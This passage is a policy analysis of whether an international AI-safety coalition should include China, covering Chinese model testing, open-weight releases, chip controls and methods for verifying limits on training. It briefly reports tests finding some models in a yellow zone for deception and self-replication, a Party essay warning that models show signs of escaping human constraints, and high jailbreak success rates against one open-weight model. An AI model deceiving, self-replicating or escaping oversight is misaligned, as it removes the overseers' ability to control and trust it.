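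The chairmen compared this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The comparison works better for how hard the technology is to remove than for how much control Beijing has over it. Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server, although a model can carry hidden flaws from its training. A coalition could make rules for companies that use such models on its own territory, but those rules would not apply to users elsewhere.

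China may not keep releasing its models' weights openly. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Who tests models in China

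China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in public at the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, found that its main function was to represent China in international AI discussions. It was not a central testing body like Britain's institute, and it had no power to stop a model's release.

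The member institutions do the testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, runs a safety benchmark. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more to test for the dangers that worry Western institutes. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of Chinese and Western models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The researchers sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached red. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models.

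This is serious work on the right subjects, and a foreign institute could use it. But companies do not have to pass a laboratory's published tests before release. China's binding rules for public AI services focus more on content than on catastrophic misuse.

### What Chinese developers promise and what they release

Chinese companies have made promises much like those of their Western rivals. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of commitments that covers testing by simulated attackers and the security of their systems, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). But in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the American evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with a published safety framework,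 and none was Chinese. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model alongside a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of an older OpenAI model.

GLM-5.3 is the hardest model to reconcile with those promises. On 17 September 2026 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so the comparison deserves some caution. But AISI, which doesn't sell AI models, recorded no refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro in its cyber tests.

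Some of this comes from open release and has little to do with China. Users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, and the House committees put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. But a company can withhold the weights of a model with that ability, as Anthropic did in April, and Zhipu knew, or could have known, what its model could do.

### Real concern or diplomacy

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on loss of control, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong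 post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

One reading is that the concern is real. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the journal would be an odd place for a message meant only for foreigners. Before the essay appeared, a national standards committee had listed loss of human control as an AI risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, and the Shanghai laboratory was testing for deception and self-replication even earlier. Scientists who wanted only to make China look responsible would have had little reason to publish yellow-zone results for Chinese models.

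The other reading is that Beijing talks about safety because doing so helps China abroad. The essay was about global governance, where China was promoting its own organisation, WAICO, while Trump rejected international rules. CnAISDA debuted at a foreign summit and has mostly had a diplomatic role. Above all, the state encourages open release to gain influence, and Zhipu was able to publish GLM-5.3, with safeguards that barely worked, two months before the essay.

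The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. Researchers and at least some people near the top of the party appear to take loss of control seriously, but that concern has not yet visibly stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model. A government can also worry about losing control of AI while tolerating the risk of cyber misuse. Restrictions on foreign access would not prove that Beijing is acting on safety concerns, since it might want them for commercial reasons. A Chinese decision to delay or withhold a strong model at home on safety grounds, despite some loss to its developer, would be better evidence.

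## The argument for a coalition without China

Nobody can be sure how China would behave as a member, but a group of American allies could start work without finding out. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked governments for something close to that. The case for such a coalition has five premises:

1. Its members hold the frontier models and control the supply of chips.
2. Binding the members therefore removes much of the risk.
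3. A few like-minded states can agree sooner, and on more, than a large and divided group.
4. Access to chips, models and markets can bring outsiders to follow the rules.
5. Forming the coalition does not make outsiders behave worse.

If the first two claims are true, the coalition does some good by itself. If the third is true, it is also quicker to set up, and if the fourth is true, its rules would extend to other countries. The fifth matters because making China more reckless could cancel out the coalition's benefits.

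### The lunch at Évian and OpenAI's September proposal

The companies made their case on 17 June 2026 at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, during the summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Most of what outsiders know about the conversation comes from people who spoke anonymously to CNBC and from a briefing by OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* draws on both, and in its account the three best-known executives did not all ask for the same thing:

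- Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, according to two people.
- Amodei also wanted countries to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on a trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, according to one of the two. He named cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence as areas of shared risk.
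- Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate, according to OpenAI.

Of these remarks, only Amodei's mention China, and they concern trade. A government can refuse to sell China chips and still invite Chinese scientists to a meeting on testing. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) says the executives jointly proposed leaving China out, but it doesn't quote Hassabis or Altman saying so. OpenAI's Chris Lehane came closer to proposing exclusion after the lunch, when he told reporters about a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

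The lunch produced no binding commitments. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to CNBC's sources, and Trump called the meeting "excellent".

OpenAI's September proposal for US-led standards is more open than Lehane's remark suggests. The company wanted the standards to be written in consultation with developers of both open and closed models, and not to favour particular companies, countries or business models, Constantin reports. Nothing in those terms would stop a Chinese developer from following the standards. The rules on incidents would cover failures during testing as well as after release, an OpenAI official told Curi.

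OpenAI had argued in June, in its blueprint for a federal framework, that the United States should lead. It said no company could match the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Those are good reasons to let American officials run the most sensitive tests, but weaker reasons for other countries to trust the results, because outsiders cannot check a finding that rests on classified evidence.

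### Who holds the models and the chips

American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly four to eight months in released models, but the coalition's control over chips is a stronger advantage. A group of supplier states already controls exports of equipment that could help make a nuclear bomb. Belfield notes that each of those items has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, so five governments could control the supply. Chips also go out of date within a few years or even months, so it would be hard for a country to stockpile them before a ban.

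But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Belfield's plan assumes that progress will continue to come mainly from more computing power, and he accepts that big improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the plan. He also wrote in 2024 that, by most assessments, chip smuggling was small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

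A defender of the premise can answer that the coalition doesn't need a monopoly, because reaching each dangerous ability first gives its members some months to prepare. Their control of chips would also matter more if training became much more expensive. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, on tens of millions of top-end chips. China's record so far is a reason not to rely on that forecast. The premise is fairly safe for the next frontier model, but much less safe for models a few months older, which can already be dangerous.

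The members of a chip coalition would also differ from those of a testing coalition. Taiwan does not belong to the network of safety institutes, and the Netherlands takes part only through the European Union. If OpenAI's standards developed from that network, as the company proposed, they would start without Taiwan, one of the governments most needed to enforce a rule on chips.

### How much the members would have to bind themselves

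International rules for frontier models could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, by Belfield's count, and that is few enough to supervise. In the earlier invented example, strict rules for coalition members alone cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic release from 19% to 10.9%.

None of the companies' proposals would bind anyone. Governments could adopt or ignore OpenAI's September standards. OpenAI also promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". The G7's work on AI since 2023 has produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules, and Trump rejects global regulation. If members follow a rule only when it suits them, they cannot reach the 10.9% in the example.

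Supporters of a coalition reply that members can bind their own companies through national law, without a treaty. On 12 June 2026, five days before the lunch, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic complied by disabling both models worldwide. The United States can therefore stop a frontier model within days, but it has no agreement with its allies about when to do so.

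*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) outlines a national law under which a regulator would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The paper's example threshold for models is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so a regulator would have to keep raising it to avoid requiring licences for ordinary models.

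Their scheme leaves out AI that a state builds for its own military or intelligence services. They expected serious risks to arise first in civilian AI, and arms control to take longer. A coalition could therefore bind every company on its territory without covering its members' most secret projects.

### Whether allies agree sooner, and on more

Small groups have moved quickly on AI. The network of safety institutes first met six months after governments agreed to form it. Trager and colleagues recommended agreeing on the structure of an international AI organisation within six months, and thought that any near-term agreement might have to start with a few states. They also thought that starting small would leave the founders with a working organisation if wider talks failed, and that this might persuade the others to settle.

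Bodies with restricted membership also tend to have slightly more formal structure. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Council of Europe's AI convention scored four. The network of safety institutes, which excludes China, scored three, the same as the UN's panel and dialogue. A high score also doesn't mean that a body's members agree on much.

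The American order of 12 June is the best reason to doubt that the allies are like-minded. It blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), and the French president came to the Évian summit looking for a way to restore access for "trusted partners". Europeans had begun talking about an American "kill switch", and Europe and Canada were already trying to rely less on American technology companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Making China the elephant in the room*, reports that the summit confronted the G7's reliance on American AI and on Chinese energy supply chains.

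Even a short interruption in access gives an ally reasons to build its own models, or to keep a downloaded Chinese one that Washington cannot switch off. It also affects how allies interpret American offers, such as Lehane's description of standards as a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. A government that trusts the United States will find that offer attractive, but one that has just lost access can hear it as a threat.

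The same events also support the premise. Carney and Macron responded to the cut by seeking a closer arrangement with Washington, and Macron planned to push for European access. Allies who fear another cut have a strong interest in rules on when one is allowed. They also have bargaining power, since American companies cannot get their chips without Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

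The existing plans would not give the allies that assurance. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, approval would satisfy one condition for receiving chips and models, but the exporting state could still refuse for other reasons, so the United States could cut off an ally that had followed every rule. A small coalition would probably agree on how to test models sooner than the UN could. Agreeing on access, which the allies care about most, would be much harder unless the United States accepted some limit on its power to withdraw it.

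### Access as a reward and a threat

Altman's July plan would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted by SiliconANGLE. On its face that could include China. Trager and colleagues had worked out a fuller version three years earlier, which they call jurisdictional certification. A jurisdiction here is a state, or a bloc such as the EU, that makes and enforces its own laws. The scheme would work as follows:

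1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators, help other countries to build their own and agree on minimum standards.
2. A group of aligned states founds an International AI Organization, which develops these into detailed standards for governments, AI companies and data centres.
3. The organisation certifies jurisdictions, not companies. It checks that a country has written the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
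4. Members refuse to import products if AI from an uncertified jurisdiction went into making them.
5. Members also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified jurisdictions.
6. In the stronger version, a country must put both trade rules into its own law before it can be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker hurts the punisher too, so each member would rather leave it to the others. Under this proposal, a member that stopped enforcing the trade rules would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the same incentives could lead others to follow if one big market left, and the agreement could then shrink back to its weaker form or collapse.

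National regulators would keep inspecting companies in their own countries, which would limit how many foreigners see a laboratory's secrets. A country too small to run a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead. Ho and colleagues recommend similar help because it would let more countries meet the standards and gain access.

Aviation already makes access conditional in much this way, and China takes part. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, although it belongs to the organization and so has a say in those standards. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had not achieved their intended effects, but that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

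Belfield's agency would inspect more directly, monitoring companies and computing clusters themselves as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear plants. He thinks it is more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, because America and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to chip controls and the West fears espionage. The agency would grow out of the safety institutes in stages. The institutes would first test models together, then turn their methods into common safeguards at the AI summits, and then check whether companies kept their published promises. Auditors would visit data centres only after those steps.

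A separate agreement on chips would give the agency's findings some force. Belfield models it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its parties to export nuclear material to states without international safeguards. He divides this agreement into stages too:

1. Members register every top-end AI chip and record its owner. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start.
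2. Each seller and buyer documents the handover of chips, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. One would confirm a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal, and another would slow or stop a chip that did not receive regular authorisation.
4. Members withhold large quantities of these chips from any state that the agency has not found compliant. A state that later complies can buy them again.

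*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies this plan as a multilateral treaty whose inspectors would have authority in every signatory state. The current American government would be very unlikely to admit them. It could start the register with its allies much sooner, because the register would mostly require companies to report sales they already track.

The scheme puts the least pressure on China, the country it most needs to influence. China has strong models of its own and already faces restrictions on chips, so a threat to withhold either adds little. The ban on imports would also be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and customs officers could not tell which imports contained a Chinese open-weight model. Companies inside the coalition already build these models into their own products.

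For China, then, the main incentive would be relief from existing controls, which could be very valuable because its own factories make so few advanced chips. But the controls are mainly meant to stop China from buying or building those chips, so Beijing would have to believe that Washington would let it catch up in exchange for safety inspections. If the United States sold China the chips anyway for commercial reasons, it would have less to offer.

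The scheme should work better on countries that depend on imported chips. Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of large chip buyers without effective rules for frontier AI. Such countries might resent the conditions, and other states could object to a system that allows the technology to some countries and denies it to others. Still, few of them could develop frontier AI without imported chips. A coalition could therefore prevent a "compute haven", where developers go to escape regulation, even if it never changed China's behaviour.

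### Whether exclusion makes outsiders worse

The coalition could backfire if China became less careful or if other countries gathered around a rival with weaker rules. WAICO is the obvious evidence for a rival. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), it began with 29 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

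WAICO's mandate is mainly development. China has presented it as a way to widen access to AI and help countries that are falling behind, and any sovereign state may join, whatever its political system. At its founding conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, regional centres for using AI, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The plan behind WAICO lists "safety and controllability" among its principles, but WAICO has no known power to test models or to inspect or restrict laboratories. In June, Guey and colleagues gave its design one point out of five for formal machinery, and found that China had not settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

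The order of events helps to show whether China created WAICO because others had shut it out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 2023 | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| May 2024 | Governments form the network of safety institutes without China |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang announces WAICO in Shanghai |
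| June 2026 | The companies propose a US-led coalition at Évian |
| July 2026 | WAICO is founded |
| August 2026 | Reuters reports the American draft letter on choosing sides |
| September 2026 | China and the United States agree on a channel for AI incidents |

China announced WAICO eleven months before the companies proposed their coalition at Évian, and had published the initiative behind it in 2023, so WAICO cannot have been a response to that proposal. It could still have been a response to older exclusions. Guey and colleagues call it "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. They also cite earlier research on Beijing's long-standing ambition to write AI rules rather than follow others'. A seat in the network of safety institutes would not have satisfied that ambition. China would probably have founded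 something like WAICO anyway, though exclusion gave it a better argument for recruiting members.

American pressure on third countries is a bigger problem for the premise than WAICO's founding. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, according to the Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (AsiaOne, 2026). As of August, Kazakhstan, which could supply minerals, was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

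The State Department then drafted its letter to the 35 countries that had signed a statement of shared aims on AI with Washington in June. In the draft, the department told them to "choose deliberately" and said they could not belong to initiatives whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

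The letter did not cause WAICO, since it was a response to it, but it could deepen the split. Leaving China out of a group is a much smaller step than telling other countries not to work with China. Pax Silica also deals with supplies and investment, not safety. If a safety coalition had the same members, a country that lost its place for joining WAICO could drop out of the common safety rules because of a dispute over minerals.

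Rivalry for partners might also make Chinese developers less careful. Xi used WAICO's launch to promote China's open-weight models as an alternative to American ones. A government that competes for influence by giving models away has a reason to release even a dangerous one. But Beijing was also weighing limits on foreign access to its best models that summer, so the rivalry does not always favour openness.

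China has also continued to cooperate where it sees an interest in doing so. About five weeks after the draft letter became public, Washington was exploring what Ruberry calls a possible hotline with Beijing, and within days the two governments announced their incident channel. The record is short, but it suggests that a coalition without China would not necessarily end direct dealings between Washington and Beijing.

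In the invented example, China's yearly risk had to nearly double to cancel the coalition's gain. Nobody has measured the real change, and the events of 2026 do not show one that large. The coalition could lower the danger by publishing its safety methods and by keeping its safety work separate from the contest over chips and minerals. That separation would be fairly easy in Altman's forum but harder under Amodei's reported plan, because the plan ties access to models to a chip trade that excludes China.

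## The argument that China must be a party

A coalition can make its own members more careful, but it cannot make China slow down. Anyone who wants to limit development itself, and not only test the results, has a reason to bring Beijing in from the start. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A limit on dangerous development holds only if every state able to break it accepts it.
2. China would accept some limits.
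3. Other countries could check whether China was complying.
4. China's membership would not paralyse the organisation or bend it to China's purposes.

Premise 1 rests on the weakest-link argument. Even if that argument is right, it shows only that China's agreement would be valuable. The other premises have to show that such an agreement is possible and that the organisation could still function afterwards.

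### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out in detail what a limit with China in it might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. Their agreement would halt progress towards it until that changes, potentially for decades. People could go on using today's models. The main rules are these:

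- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would defeat the agreement's inspections.

The upper limit is strict. This agreement would forbid training above it, whereas Trager and colleagues' scheme would require a licence at the same figure. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation.

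The limit on chips would make the upper limit on training, 10²⁴ operations, slow for a small group to reach. If an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, sixteen of them, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years. They would need only two weeks to reach 10²², so a small group could do some of the training that requires approval without anyone noticing. A hundred such groups linked over the internet could pass the upper limit in two weeks plus the time lost to slow connections.

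An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Other powerful states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly, but they want as many countries as possible to join the agreement.

States that stay out would first be offered incentives such as security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they still refused, the members would cut off their supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the members would "disrupt" a holdout's work on superintelligence, which could mean anything from sabotage to military force.

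The plan doesn't need every capable state to accept the limit, because two superpowers could probably force a smaller country to comply. They could not force each other, since both have nuclear weapons and strong AI companies. Premise 1 would be more accurate as "every capable state must either accept the limit or be too weak to resist it." China still has to accept under this version, because it is strong enough to resist.

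Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which fits the measured lag of four to eight months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On those figures, China's participation would make a pause about four times as long, but not permanent.

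Scher and Thiergart (2024), who want a verified agreement, note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity might preserve the American lead. The United States could then control frontier AI development through its own laws, without China, at least for a while. But a six-month lead allows a pause of only about six months, and so far neither chip controls nor security has been tight enough to extend the lead.

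None of this counts against a coalition that only tests models or shares safety methods, because Premise 1 is about limits. The premise looks right for limits that have to last longer than the lead.

### What China accepted in 2026

According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, and the September talks were the Trump administration's first dialogue with China on AI. Xi's visit to Washington that month produced the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, and the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

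The two governments' accounts match closely for September, but not for November:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet again by November | An "AI Dialogue", to meet again in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military AI (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Not mentioned |
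| Human control of AI in general (November) | A subject for the dialogue | A call by Xi, not an agreement |

The September wording comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the White House and China's State Council. Their statements differ mainly over the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The State Council kept writing "AI". The channel's unclear terms matter much more than the name. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, so a government that would rather keep quiet about an accident can decide that it didn't qualify.

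The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's statement, as Wu reported for the Associated Press. The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military incident, although it isn't a rule about AI.

On 10 November Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than a hotline, because it could prevent some incidents. But each government would still decide what to test and what to do about a bad result.

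After the Shenzhen summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no rule or mechanism. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't support this. It reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, and it mentions AI safety only in Xi's call for coordination and human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches. The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" is therefore weak evidence that China accepted anything specific.

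Bessent's claim about military AI is more definite. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a "major military operation" without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the broad rule but perhaps not the narrow one. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

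China may well have agreed to something like this. Xi's general call for human control is consistent with it, and in 2024 the two countries had agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. But without a Chinese statement or a shared text, it would be hard to show later that China had broken such an agreement.

None of these steps limits development. The incident channel is for emergencies, and the military rule covers how armed forces use AI they already have. In 2026 China showed that it would talk, share warnings and perhaps accept limits on use, but it did not agree to cap training or hold back a model.

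China does have a reason to consider a cap. A freeze sets the leader back most, and Scher and colleagues accept that under theirs the United States would give up its technological lead. China has far less computing power, so it would also gain from a rule that stopped the United States from using its extra computing power for bigger training runs. In return, China would have to give up hope of overtaking the United States and let inspectors into its data centres.

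The United States might be harder to persuade to sign than China. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in November Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Chinese commentators have their own doubts about American motives. Before the September summit, many argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI further, according to Asia Times. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, which now also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But because the same government restricts China's access to chips, Beijing could reasonably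 suspect that a limit on training would serve the same purpose.

### How others could check

Scher and Thiergart wrote their survey of verification methods in November 2024 for roughly this situation, in which the United States and China have an agreement and each suspects that the other is cheating with a state's resources. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what the chips are doing and whether the model they test is the real one. The main methods, with their readiness at the time of the survey, are these:

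| Method | What it would detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips leaving a data centre | Usable at once, with physical access |
| Chips report their own location | Chips moved to another country | Needs new or added hardware that resists tampering |
| Records of all computing work, with some of it run again | A forbidden training run hidden in false records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
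| Measurements such as power use | Training disguised as other work | Difficult if a state is cheating, easier with temporary access to code |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Equipment that could link many groups for training (the limits also obstruct such training) | Likely to need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Under two years to design and test one version |
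| Tests inside a sealed part of a chip | A substitute model presented for testing | Simple versions close, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of breach, including secret projects | Usable, with strong precedent |

Most of the methods start from a list of chips. Scher and Thiergart think following chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The chip register that Belfield proposes for a coalition would also start from a list of chips.

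A data centre's operator would log every job its chips do. Inspectors would check these records by rerunning a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They would then add up the chip-hours they could not account for and check that these were too few for a forbidden run.

The last step can be very demanding. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can supply 24 million chip-hours in the 100 days before an inspection. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.3% of the total, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for nearly 98% of the centre's chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁶, a run would take about 56 million chip-hours, more than the centre could supply in that time, and inspectors would have nothing to check. This makes a strict limit like Scher and colleagues' harder to verify than a loose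 one.

Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips avoids much of this work. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Engineers could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give them only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users, but it could not efficiently join others in a big training run. Inspectors would need to examine the hardware but not any code, so a company would reveal fewer secrets.

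The secure processor would allow more detailed checks by saving snapshots of a chip's memory and comparing them with the job the operator declared. It would do this inside a case that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could fit one version to existing chips. But a year later, Scher and colleagues still planned to begin with inspectors who had continuing physical access to the chips.

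A good inspection system also has to start with a reasonably complete list of chips, which would be hard to compile in China. Owners of smuggled chips have reason not to report them. If 1% of the 660,000 H100s in Epoch AI's middle estimate worked together at the assumed speed, they could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half days. Inspectors would also have to watch Huawei's factories, because chips that China made for itself would not appear in records from Nvidia and its suppliers.

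Monitors would need to watch more than training. Scher and Thiergart focused on the first and largest stage of training but expected that an agreement might later have to cover further training and the use of finished models. Human sources could fill some gaps, but an engineer in China who told foreigners about a secret state project would take an enormous personal risk.

Scher and Thiergart still conclude that countries could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had the political will and some help from the country under inspection. They also found that most of the methods needed years of research first, but physical access can often replace the missing technology. So premise 3 holds for rough checks inside declared data centres, if China lets inspectors in, and is much weaker for hidden chips. The United States would presumably have to admit Chinese inspectors in return,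 and neither government has offered anything like that.

### Whether a Chinese seat would paralyse the organisation

An organisation could have a workable rule and good inspectors and still fail because its members disagreed. If it decided by consensus, China could block a finding against a Chinese company or trade its vote for relief from chip controls. Chinese officials might also learn from tests of American models, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon shows where the model succeeds. China's AI rules focus heavily on content, so Beijing might want "safety" to include political control over what models write.

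The harm a veto does depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Suppose the United States and China must both approve any change to a limit on training. If the limit stays in force until both vote to lift it, either country can protect it by refusing. But better algorithms make a fixed limit weaker every year, and either country could let that continue by refusing to lower the limit. One remedy would be a limit that fell automatically unless both voted to stop it. Votes on punishing a violation are more difficult, because the accused government would never vote against itself. Each side would therefore need the right to respond on its own, for instance by suspending its part of the agreement.

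Each government could run the sensitive tests itself, checking its own companies' models for weapons dangers and sharing only the method and a graded result. This would reveal less to the other side but require it to take more on trust.

China's record on treaties supports both sides of the dispute. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea rejected much of China's claim to the South China Sea. China had ratified the convention, but it refused to take part in the case or accept the ruling. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for commercial gain. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise, which China denied.

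Another case turned out better. After 2012, emissions of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas, rose in eastern China even though the Montreal Protocol had banned its production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the emissions. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had returned to around their earlier level.

The United States is not an ideal treaty partner either. It has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention, and in 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the United States would still honor an AI agreement after its next election.

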